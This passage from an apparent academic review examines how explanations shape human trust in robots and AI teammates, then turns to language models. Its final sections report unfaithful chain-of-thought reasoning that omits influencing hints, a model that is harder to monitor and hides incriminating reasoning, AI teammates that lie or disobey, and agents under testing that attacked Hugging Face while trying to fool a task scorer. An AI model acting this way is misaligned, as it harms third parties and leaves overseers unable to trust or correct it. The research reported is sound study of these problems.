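People benefited from being able to tell which recommendations to doubt. Someone reading the two-sensor report could doubt the camera, but she couldn't be sure whether there were gunmen this time. If the camera had found nothing but the microphone had picked up an unfriendly conversation, she had good reason to put the gear on. The confidence figure helped in a similar way, because conflicting readings lowered it when the robot was wrong. It would have been much less useful if the microphone had failed too, since the robot might then have reported high confidence in a wrong recommendation.

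People who heard only the confidence figure also said they understood how the robot made its decisions (5.51 out of 7), although the figure contained no information about this. Wang and colleagues find this concerning and point out that these people would not have known to repair the camera.

### High trust in an unreliable robot

People who heard useful explanations trusted the faulty robot about as much as others trusted the perfect one. Their trust may still have been accurate, because a robot that gives some warning of its errors is more useful than one that gives none, and people may have been rating that usefulness. The trust questionnaire included the statement "The robot is aware of its own limitations", so a robot that admitted doubt deserved a higher score. Trust and compliance were only moderately correlated (0.43).

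People's ratings of a robot can also depend on their own performance. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed these data and data from a later experiment in which people searched 45 buildings. In both experiments, the robot's readings and advice were scripted, so people with the same version of the robot heard the same advice, and differences in how often they were right came from their own choices.

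Participants who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, agreeing more strongly with statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare." Each extra correct decision was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.10 points higher in the second. People therefore seem to have judged the robot's motives partly by things it couldn't control. Gurney and colleagues compare this to blaming a colleague's character for a result caused by circumstances.

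The second experiment is better evidence for this. The analysis of the first appears to treat the robot's ability and its explanations as having separate effects, although the explanations mattered much more with the faulty robot, so some of the link between success and benevolence could come from the explanations. Both results are also only correlations, and people who paid closer attention may have both chosen better and liked the robot more. Still, the results are a reason not to take an answer such as "it cares about me" as a considered judgement about a machine's goals.

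### Working out what a drone prefers

People can also work out a machine's goals by watching it, without any explanation. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) had 400 people play an online game with a simulated drone. In each round, players either let the drone choose between two locations or gave up points to choose for it. The drone first searched for targets in different kinds of weather, then made maps and fought fires.

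Some of the drones were more capable than others. In rain, for instance, a capable drone succeeded 83 per cent of the time and a less capable one never did. They also differed in how much they liked risk. Each drone chose the location with the highest expected utility, using the function

U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) / α

where o is the number of points won, and α was 0.8 for cautious drones and −0.2 for drones that liked risk. Suppose one location offers 2 points for certain and the other an even chance of 6 points or nothing. The cautious drone values the first at 1.00 and the second at 0.62, so it takes the certain points. The other values them at 2.46 and 5.80, so it gambles.

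Players who watched the drones search generally noticed that they differed in capability and in attitude to risk. Their estimates of capability carried over more to mapping, which also involved taking photographs, and their estimates of attitude to risk carried over more to fire-fighting, which also involved a risky choice.

Both estimates affected whether players let the drone decide, but the effect of its perceived attitude to risk depended on the player's own. Cautious players were less willing to hand over control the more they thought the drone liked risk (a coefficient of −1.80), while players who preferred the riskier option became more willing (+2.19). A model that used only players' overall trust predicted their decisions much worse than one that also included both estimates and the players' own preferences.

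Xie and colleagues call the drone's attitude to risk its "intention", though in folk psychology it is closer to a desire or a valuing. The result supports the view that people use what they think a machine wants when deciding whether to rely on it. That gives designers a reason to make a machine's preferences easy to work out, but a drone could display "prefers high-risk targets" without talking like a person. The researchers reported whether players handed over control but not whether they were right to, so the experiment didn't measure calibration.

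When a less capable drone stuck to easy locations, it often succeeded, and some of its partners wrongly decided that it was highly capable but cautious. The researchers had told half of the players that another person was controlling the drone, although a program always was. Among this drone's partners, 52.5 per cent of those told this made the mistake, compared with 22.5 per cent of the others.

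Players also reported more trust when they thought their partner was human, but they did not hand over control significantly more often.

### Showing people what the robot is doing

Researchers can also show people a robot's plans or goals while it works. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) used demonstrations by people wearing a force-sensing glove to teach a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. One part of the system learned which sequences of steps, such as push, twist and pull, tend to open a bottle. Another used the forces on the robot's gripper to predict the next step. The robot did best when it combined the two.

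The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups and showed them a video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing. One group saw only the videos. A second also saw the robot's planned steps as it worked, a third saw the forces on its gripper in colour, and a fourth saw both displays. The fifth read a short summary at the end, for example that the key actions were pushing and twisting the cap three times each. Everyone rated how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle, from 0 to 100, and then predicted its actions in a new video without any explanation.

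People who saw the robot's planned steps, with or without the forces, trusted it more and predicted its actions better than people who saw only the videos. Seeing the forces alone made no significant difference to trust or prediction. The summary improved prediction but not trust, so an explanation can help people understand a robot without making them trust it more.

Edmonds and colleagues count accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, but someone can accurately predict that a robot is about to drop the bottle without trusting it. The experiment also doesn't measure reliance, since nobody had to decide whether to use the robot. The five groups make ten pairs to compare. After a strict correction for that many comparisons, the improvement in prediction from seeing the steps would still be significant, but the differences in trust (p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03) would not.

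The researchers call the display of steps "mechanistic" because it describes a process, and the display of forces "functional" because it shows the effects of the robot's actions. But the display of steps, which lists what the robot will do next, is also the part of the system most like an intention. The researchers suggest it made people feel that the robot was making rational decisions. So people may have preferred it because it resembled a person's plan, or because "twist" is easier to understand than a patch of red on a gripper.

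For *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) built a robot to search a room for people. Its six drives, each with a priority, included roaming, avoiding obstacles, detecting humans and sleeping to save its battery. A screen listed the drives and highlighted whichever was active.

In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, about half of them with the display. In the other, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in person, some of them with the display on. Everyone described what the robot was doing and why. A researcher then scored each person's answers out of 6 for accuracy, without knowing who had seen the display.

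| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy, in person | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said the robot was thinking, video | 36% | 65% |
| Said the robot was thinking, in person | 46% | 56% |

The display greatly improved accuracy in both experiments. But labels such as "Detect Human" revealed part of the answer, and Wortham and colleagues say the drives can be thought of as goals. The display therefore showed people the robot's goals, though not in first-person statements such as "I want to find a person." Some answers were still far from the truth. One viewer with a science or technology background thought the robot might be mapping the room to throw something into a bucket.

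People who could see the robot's program at work understood the robot better, but did not rate it as more intelligent. More of them said that it was thinking than did people who could not see the program, although the difference was barely significant with the video and not significant in person. The researchers had expected seeing the program to make people less inclined to describe the robot in human terms. Making a machine more transparent may therefore not discourage people from talking about its mind, contrary to what those who want its machine nature to be visible might hope.

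Of those who watched the video without the display, 68 per cent said they understood what the robot was trying to do, though their average accuracy was below 2 out of 6. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot say aloud which behaviour it was selecting, and found this improved understanding about as much as the visual display did. But according to *Using other minds*, a talking robot also makes people much more confident that they understand what they see on video, so it might deceive them more easily than a silent one.

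### Trusting robots too much

People overtrust a robot when they trust it more than its reliability justifies. An explanation can cause this by making a failure seem excusable. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study in which Mary Dzindolet's team told people in advance why an automated aid might make mistakes. People then trusted the aid more even though it was unreliable, and the explanation did not help them tell which of its answers were wrong. A robot can truthfully and clearly explain that its camera sometimes misses gunmen, but someone standing outside a building also needs to know whether it has missed one now.

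People may also obey a robot that they have good reason to doubt. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Maha Salem's team in which people complied with an incompetent robot when the consequences were fairly trivial. These people didn't necessarily overtrust the robot, because they may have gone along with its odd requests out of politeness or curiosity. An experimenter would have to make the consequences more serious to find out whether people trust the robot's judgment over their own.

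In an emergency, people have little time to judge an explanation. Nayyar (2020) considers a robot that guides people out of a building. If it explains itself, more people may follow it, but they may also lose time listening. Emergency workers train to avoid conversation for this reason. The number of followers would be a poor measure of an explanation's value, because persuading people to follow a robot that didn't know the way out would be disastrous.

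The effects of an explanation may also fade. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), people supervised a robot while doing another task, and the researchers measured trust by their behaviour. An explanation affected people's trust at first, but after several trials those who had received one trusted the robot no differently from those who hadn't. Their survey answers did not show this change. A single session with a new robot could therefore exaggerate how much an explanation matters to someone who works with it every day, and a questionnaire might not reveal the error.

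In an article on explanation and trust in AI, Atf and Lewis note that many studies have found that explanations have no effect on trust, or even reduce it. They suggest this may be because people already hold opposing views, find the explanation too technical, suspect that it is meant to manipulate them, or distrust any explanation from an AI. They also describe a tension between explanation and trust, since explanations encourage people to check a system's reasoning, while trusting it fully means not checking all the time.

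A decrease in trust is a good result if the system is unreliable, so the average effect of explanations on trust is a poor measure of calibration, even across many studies. An explanation that lowered trust in bad systems and raised it equally in good ones would have an average effect of zero, even though it would do what users need.

### Varying only the wording

None of these experiments gave people the same information with and without reference to beliefs and desires, and then measured reliance. Researchers could easily adapt the missions with the faulty robot to do this. One group would hear "I think the cafe is dangerous, because I heard people making threats." The other would hear "Assessment: dangerous. The microphone detected threatening speech." Both robots would make the same mistakes and give the same signs of doubt.

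The wording would improve calibration if the first group followed more of the robot's right advice and less of its wrong advice. If the group followed more of both, the wording would only make the robot more persuasive, and researchers who measured only trust or compliance could mistake that for a success.

The groups would have to be larger than those in the original experiment, Wang and colleagues' *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, which had between 18 and 31 people for each version of the robot. Those groups were large enough to detect the large effect of a useful sensor report, but probably not a small effect of the words "I think". To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between a group that follows 30 per cent of the wrong advice and one that follows 40 per cent, a researcher would need about 350 wrong recommendations in each group. Most people in the original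 experiment heard only about four, so each group would need roughly 90 people, or more if each person tends to respond to the robot's mistakes in the same way.

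## Experiments on human-machine teams

People who work alongside a machine usually have less time to think about what it tells them than people who only take its advice. Suppose a porter and a robot are pushing a hospital bed down a corridor, one at each end. The porter has to know which way the robot will turn before it turns, and the robot has to respond if she stops to let someone pass. People coordinate like this with each other partly by working out what the other person intends. So if any kind of work requires machines that people can understand in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, it should be work like this.

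### What joint work requires

The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose account of intention Bridewell draws on, also described what makes an activity shared. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it, makes plans that fit with the other's, and is ready to help the other, and both know all this. If one plans to paint the whole house red and the other plans to paint it blue, they still need to agree on a color. A robot without intentions can't literally meet these conditions. But the porter may care only about their practical effects, such as that the robot slows down when she does and keeps helping until the bed is moved.

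Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that people working together must be able to predict one another's attitudes as well as their actions. Common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people share and know they share, makes this easier. If a porter and a robot both have the information that the lift is out of order, the porter can turn towards the ramp without explaining why.

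People seldom spell out their agreement to work together. They rely on subtle signals that the other person is still taking part, as Klein, Woods and colleagues point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They may also develop a protocol in which the person receiving a signal acknowledges it, says how they understood it, and shows that they are getting ready to act. When the porter calls "left at the lifts", the robot could beep, announce "turning left at the lifts" and slow down. She can use all three signals without thinking about what the robot believes, and the announcement lets her correct it if it misheard.

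Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say in *How to make automated systems team players* that users must be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they need to. A machine could meet both requirements without mentioning its beliefs or intentions. The table shows how simple signals could meet the requirements of joint work, and where they might not be enough.

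| Requirement | A signal that could meet it | Where the signal may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move | A light that flashes before each turn | The robot meets an obstacle for which it has no signal |
| Common ground | A map on a screen that both use | Someone locks a door after the robot last updated the map |
| Commitment | An arrival time that the robot reliably keeps | The plan changes, and the porter needs to know what the robot will still try to do |
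| Redirection | A stop button | The porter wants the robot to pursue a different goal |

In the case of the locked door, the porter has to realise that the robot will act on information that is no longer true, which is the same reasoning people use in a false-belief task. But she could make the same prediction by thinking "its map is out of date" instead of "it believes the door is open". She needs the idea that the robot's information can be wrong, and folk psychology is one way of expressing it.

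The machine may need these concepts more than the person does, because people really do have beliefs and intentions. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) argues that teamwork mostly means coordinating thought rather than movement, and that people have many expectations of their teammates, some unconscious. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* adds that people and machines should explain themselves to each other.

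According to this 2019 paper, team members who don't understand one another may need a partner to explain a motivation, intention or assumption, and the machine should be able to ask for such an explanation as well as give one. If the porter suddenly stops, for example, the robot might need to find out whether she wants to rest or has seen a patient in the way. A robot could interpret her behavior in terms of beliefs and intentions without describing itself in those terms.

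### Showing a goal through movement

The way a machine moves can also show people what it is about to do. In 2013, the roboticist Anca Dragan and her colleagues distinguished between predictable and legible movement. A robot's movement is predictable if people who know its goal would expect it, and legible if people who don't know the goal can work it out early.

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for one of two cups that stand side by side. Someone watching can estimate which cup it is reaching for with Bayes' rule:

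P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

A person watching a robot arm reach for one of two cups starts by giving each cup a 50 per cent chance of being the goal. If the arm reaches straight ahead, its early path may suit both cups equally well, and she learns nothing. If it swings out to the right, and this path is four times as likely when the goal is the right-hand cup as when it is the left-hand one, she can raise the right-hand cup's chance to 80 per cent. But the swing would look odd to someone who had asked for that cup and expected the arm to go straight to it. Whether a movement helps a person depends on what she already knows, as with the explanations of the kitchen robot.

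Legible movement gives people a reason to interpret robots by their goals. To predict which cup a robot arm will pick up, a watcher has to assume that the arm is moving sensibly towards something. She doesn't have to attribute beliefs to it, and it doesn't have to say anything. It only has to behave as its movement led her to expect, by picking up that cup.

In 2020, Felix Gervits and colleagues reported that human-robot teams performed better when the robots used a shared mental model, a common representation of the task and the team. People would describe the kind of information in such a model as beliefs and goals, so the result gives some support to the idea that robots work better with people when their internal workings resemble human thinking. But robots that share information also coordinate better with each other, which could help the team even if the person never thinks about what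 the robots believe.

### Explaining disobedience and lies

Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, gave 156 people online scenarios about a human or AI teammate and studied how the teammate's explanations affected trust in it and the perceived effectiveness of the team. People trusted an AI more when it explained why it had disobeyed a human's order, but less when it explained why it had lied to humans.

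One possible reason is that an explanation can show that disobedience served the team. The porter may accept that the robot ignored her order to turn left if it tells her that a child was behind the bed. Explaining a lie, however, may show that it was not a mistake. If the robot wrongly said that the lift was broken, she might blame a faulty sensor until it explained that it wanted her to take the ramp. This would fit Malle's finding that people judge ambiguous behaviour to be intentional when they hear a reason for it. Zhang and colleagues also found that participants' gender and ethical outlook affected how they saw the AI, so people may react differently to the same explanation.

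A drop in trust may be a good result here, as with an unreliable machine. If designers judged explanations by how much they increase trust, they would have a reason to let a machine explain its disobedience and keep quiet about its lies.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports user studies in which laypeople seemed open to an agent deceiving them when this was guaranteed to benefit the team. But a real machine can rarely guarantee this. A robot with better sensors than a hospital porter might be confident that she should take the ramp and lie to get her to do so, without knowing that a nurse is waiting for her by the lift. The book suggests that people might judge a machine more harshly for a lie that went wrong than for an honest mistake.

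*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that machines should sometimes refuse orders, much as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic. It says that a refusal may reduce trust if it goes against people's intuitions, even when the outcome is good, so the machine must be able to explain why it overrode the order. It also calls for clear limits on when a machine may act on its own, and for human designers to keep ultimate control. Zhang and colleagues' results support the need for explanation, but they concern people's opinions of imagined teammates. They don't show whether such explanations help a team get more done, or whether reasons work better than mechanistic explanations, such as "the rear sensor detected an obstacle".

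In *Towards Ethical AI*, 40 teams of two people and one autonomous teammate each completed three missions in a simulated environment. In each mission, the autonomous teammate did something ethical or unethical, then apologised or denied wrongdoing. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* describes focus groups with people who had done a similar task. The teammate's apologies and denials did not repair their trust, although they felt they could still trust it to perform tasks. Apologies use familiar human language, so such language may do little for trust once people disapprove of what the machine did.

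*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* also used teams of three, with a person secretly playing the AI. Unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust, but trust did not appear to be related to how well individuals performed. A change in trust is therefore weak evidence of a change in the team's results.

People in a team also learn about a machine from each other. For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams that included an AI. They found that a trusted teammate can spread trust or distrust of the AI, an effect that experiments with one person and one machine cannot show. For example, a porter whose colleague says "that robot always gets stuck at the ramp" may pay little attention to what the robot says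 about itself.

### Whether explanations improve results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The researchers expressed differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

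In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people did considerably better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). In one of these studies, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. But in identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

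Neither an explanation from the AI nor a statement of its confidence made a significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to pay less attention to both. However, the experiments varied greatly, and helpful explanations in some could have cancelled out harmful ones in others.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same studies and found some evidence of this. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practising or finding out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each decision. Explanations were associated with better results in those conditions than in the others.

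| Combination of people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Explanations, without the correct answers | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
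| Explanations, with the correct answers | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows come from Berger and colleagues, and the others from Vaccaro and colleagues. Someone who sees both an explanation and the correct answer can learn which explanations go with mistakes. The people who searched buildings with the faulty robot could learn in a similar way, because they died if they wrongly trusted it.

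The evidence for this is still weak. Only 24 results come from conditions with both explanations and correct answers, and their interval includes zero. None of the studies varied whether people received the correct answers, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary this directly.

An explanation can also do harm if it persuades people without informing them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explanations increased blind trust in the AI rather than appropriate reliance. A version designed to make people think harder when the AI had low confidence did not significantly improve the team's accuracy. Explanations by human experts helped no more than the AI's. This last result counts against the idea that an explanation helps more when it resembles a person's, although the experts were not describing a machine's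 beliefs and goals.

These experiments have only limited bearing on joint work because they mostly tested advice rather than coordinated action. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the AI provided input and a person made the final decision. The researchers also excluded tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, such as pushing a bed that takes two, because they needed separate scores for the person and the AI. They didn't compare explanations that mention beliefs and intentions with other explanations.

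### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Some philosophers object to calling this teamwork. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson question whether terms such as "collaboration" and "co-worker" are helpful or even harmless when applied to commercial products. They argue that collaboration assumes the parties have similar status, or at least behave as if they do, so respect for human dignity and transparency may require a sharp distinction between real and false peers. Bryson also helped write the proposal, discussed earlier, that robots should make their machine nature visible.

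If they are right, a robot that says "we're nearly there, and I intend to help you with the next bed too" may mislead the porter even if it does help with the next bed. She might feel she owes it something, or blame it for an accident when she should blame the hospital or the manufacturer.

Researchers who study machines as teammates can reply that they mean the word in a practical sense. Christoffersen and Woods call a machine a team player if people can see what it is doing and redirect it, whatever its status. Chakraborti and colleagues start from what people expect of a teammate, and a designer has to take these expectations into account whether or not they are justified. This reply addresses the complaint about how researchers use the word "teammate", but not the worry about how the porter will understand it.

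Calling an AI a teammate may have little effect. In a study in *Emerging Scholars' Showcase*, 217 people read about working with an AI, which was described to some as a teammate and to others as a tool. This framing did not work as intended. When the researchers instead grouped participants by how they saw the AI, those who saw it as a teammate reported more team cohesion. But people who already felt that the team worked well together may have been more willing to see the AI as a teammate.

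*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes treating people as the handlers of AI systems. It argues that trust doesn't require transparency, since people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. It also warns that explanations alone won't solve the problem of trust, because people have to trust the explanations too. A dog handler can work well with a dog for years without an account of its reasons, because she has learned what it can do and when it becomes unreliable. But a dog behaves much the same from day to day, while a software update could change a robot overnight. Peters pointed out another difference, which is that a human colleague can answer questions and change her behaviour to fit what she said.

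*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, says that an AI system should be predictable to the people working with it. They should be able to see its planned actions, the likely results, how well it can handle upcoming situations, and how uncertain these projections are. Planned actions resemble intentions, but a screen could show all of this without describing the system as intending anything.

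The National Academies also criticise researchers for defining trust narrowly. As a result, researchers have concentrated on what makes people rely on a machine or comply with it when there is a risk, and have paid too little attention to how trust develops over many interactions and how it affects cooperation more widely. This matters because Rosenthal and Carter found that the effect of an explanation wore off after several trials.

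### Evidence of need and evidence of benefit

The team experiments don't show that teams do badly with machines that don't fit folk psychology when those machines are reliable, easy to see and easy to redirect. We would expect such teams to do badly if people needed machines to fit folk psychology. Most requirements of joint work concern what the machine will do next, and people can often learn that from a reliable signal.

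There is better evidence that some kinds of fit between machines and people are useful. Legible movement works because people look for goals, shared mental models give robots something like common knowledge, and people trust a disobedient AI more when it explains itself. However, the first two benefits don't depend on how the machine talks, and greater trust may not improve the team's work.

Talk of beliefs and intentions would be most likely to help when something happens that the designers provided no signal for. Researchers could test this by adapting the comparison of wordings proposed for the faulty robot. Porters would work for several weeks with equally reliable robots, only some of which say "I think", and then find the usual route blocked. If the porters whose robots said "I think" neither moved beds faster nor caught more of the robots' mistakes than the others, the wording would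 have made no practical difference to the team.

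## Language models that give reasons for what they do

The robots in these experiments said "I think" only because someone had programmed them to. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns to continue text from a vast amount of human writing, much of which explains what people do by what they believe and want. It can produce the sentence "I took the corridor because I thought the door was locked" even though nobody wrote that sentence or gave it a list of beliefs. Designers therefore get a match in wording without programming it, but they still have to show that the machine also matches in behaviour and mechanism.

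Developers can also change how a model describes itself through further training, and they often train models not to claim that they are conscious or have emotions. Kim, Street and colleagues, in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, found that what a model claims about its own mind can vary independently of its skill at working out what other people think. For example, a model that denies having beliefs may still correctly predict where someone will look for a hidden ball. We can't learn much about what is inside a model from whether it claims or denies having a mind.

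### Thinking, feeling and taking advice

People credit language models with some mental capacities much more readily than others. Stone (2025) reports in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* that 529 people rated ChatGPT higher for thinking than infants, animals and robots, but lower than adults. They rated it lower for experience than everything except robots.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether people who attribute mental states to a language model also rely on it more. They asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each of 40 answers, participants saw an answer they thought was ChatGPT's and could change their own. The answers they saw actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier.

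In a separate task, the participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental capacities. Ten were about intelligence, such as knowing, planning and deciding, and ten were about experience, such as fear, hope and pleasure. The average ratings were 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

People who rated ChatGPT 10 points higher for intelligence accepted roughly 3 percentage points more of the advice that contradicted their own answers. People who rated it higher for experience accepted less, but this result was much less certain (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the coefficient ran from −2.04 to −0.04). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine with emotions to be biased or unpredictable, but that emotions might make people more willing to take its advice about a relationship.

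Knowing, planning and deciding are close to the beliefs and intentions of folk psychology, so the result fits the view that people rely more on machines they think have such states. But the result is a correlation, and someone who already looks up facts with ChatGPT may call it intelligent for that reason.

The result also concerns whether people followed the advice, rather than whether they followed it only when it was right. The advice was right 62.5 per cent of the time and the participants' first answers 62.7 per cent, so when the two disagreed, the advice was right only about half the time. We estimate from the averages that people switched to the advice in about 60 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and 57 per cent of those where it was wrong. Their final answers were right 63.1 per cent of the time, hardly an improvement. They got no feedback on which answers were right,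 so they had little chance to learn when to doubt the advice.

Participants also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was, and 57 per cent allowed at least some possibility that it was. Those who gave higher ratings said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but if anything they took slightly less of its advice (−0.10). A study that measured only stated trust would have suggested that people rely more on a machine they think is conscious.

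If attributions affect reliance, how people describe a model might matter too. In Stone's study, news stories that described language models in human terms led to the same ratings as stories that described them as computation. Yet *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that describing them as companions does change such ratings. A companion has a relationship with the user, which a metaphor in a news story may not suggest. In both studies someone else described the model, so neither shows what happens when a model explains its own answer with "I thought" instead of "the data indicate".

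### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models to write a great deal of it. It reads like a person thinking aloud. Unlike the reasons the *Frogger* network made up for moves that someone else had already made, a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answer depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

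Researchers also test for influences that the reasoning leaves out. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask the question again but add that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model now answers C. Only the remark about the professor is new, so it must have changed the answer. If the model argues for C from the facts and never mentions the professor, its reasoning isn't a faithful explanation of the answer.

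In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models in this way, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail was not a sign of faithfulness. When Chen and colleagues trained a model in a way that led it to exploit hints more, it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

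Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights (the numbers a model learns in training). He gave each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29 per cent.

| Test | Hints acknowledged when they changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Chen and colleagues) | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Chen and colleagues) | 39% |
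| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of Young's 12 models | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 | 89.9% |
| All 12 models, hints that appealed to consistency | 35.5% |
| All 12 models, hints about what someone else thinks | 53.9% |

The wide range is encouraging because it shows that low rates are not inevitable. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. But the rates also depend on how researchers score the text. Young had earlier applied three scoring methods to the same cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about someone else's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

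People who use these models often read only the final answer. When Young searched for keywords, he found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. An answer is usually shorter than a chain of thought and may leave out most of the reasoning for that reason alone, so the gap does not establish Young's suggestion that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A keyword also shows only that the model mentioned the hint, perhaps to dismiss it. Still, a reader who double-checked only the answers that mentioned a hint would miss about 70 of every 100 that a hint had changed.

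A model may also mention some kinds of influence more often than others. Young reports that when Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Someone who saw it acknowledge the harmful hints might wrongly conclude that it reports everything that influences it.

None of this shows that the models are lying. People who justified choosing a face they had rejected were sincere, and a model may also give plausible reasons without anything inside it that works like an intention to deceive. The tests also cover only cases where a planted hint changed the answer, so a rate of 25 per cent doesn't mean that three-quarters of a model's explanations are false.

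The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the model's tendency to say yes may explain both answers better than either argument does. Reasoning models did better than other models on this test but were still not entirely faithful.

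### Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor

A chain of thought can be useful without being completely faithful. If a model usually writes down its plan before it does something dangerous, a person or program reading the text can step in. Researchers call this property monitorability. A text with nothing false in it can still be hard to monitor if it leaves out what the reader most needs to know.

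OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the model's longer safety document, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", and adds that OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

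OpenAI says that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but if the flagging relied partly on the models' written reasoning, it could also have received fewer flags because it revealed less. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. The search for belief-like states inside networks might provide some.

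### Explaining agents by what they wanted to find out

When an AI system does something alarming, people often look for a motive. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were language models that could use software tools and work for days without supervision. Each agent's assigned task was to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof.

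METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the tasks, rather than by stealing answers.

This is a reason explanation, and it depends on a false belief. Agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the data as well as whether it was correct. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got it.

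The agents' behaviour supports the explanation. Within hours of starting to share information, they had worked out how to produce the correct data for any task. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have submitted them for full marks and stopped. Instead, they kept looking for ways to satisfy or fool the scorer for days. The way the scorer really worked doesn't explain this. It makes sense if the agents thought the scorer was stricter than it was, just as a robot's detour makes sense if it thought an open door was locked.

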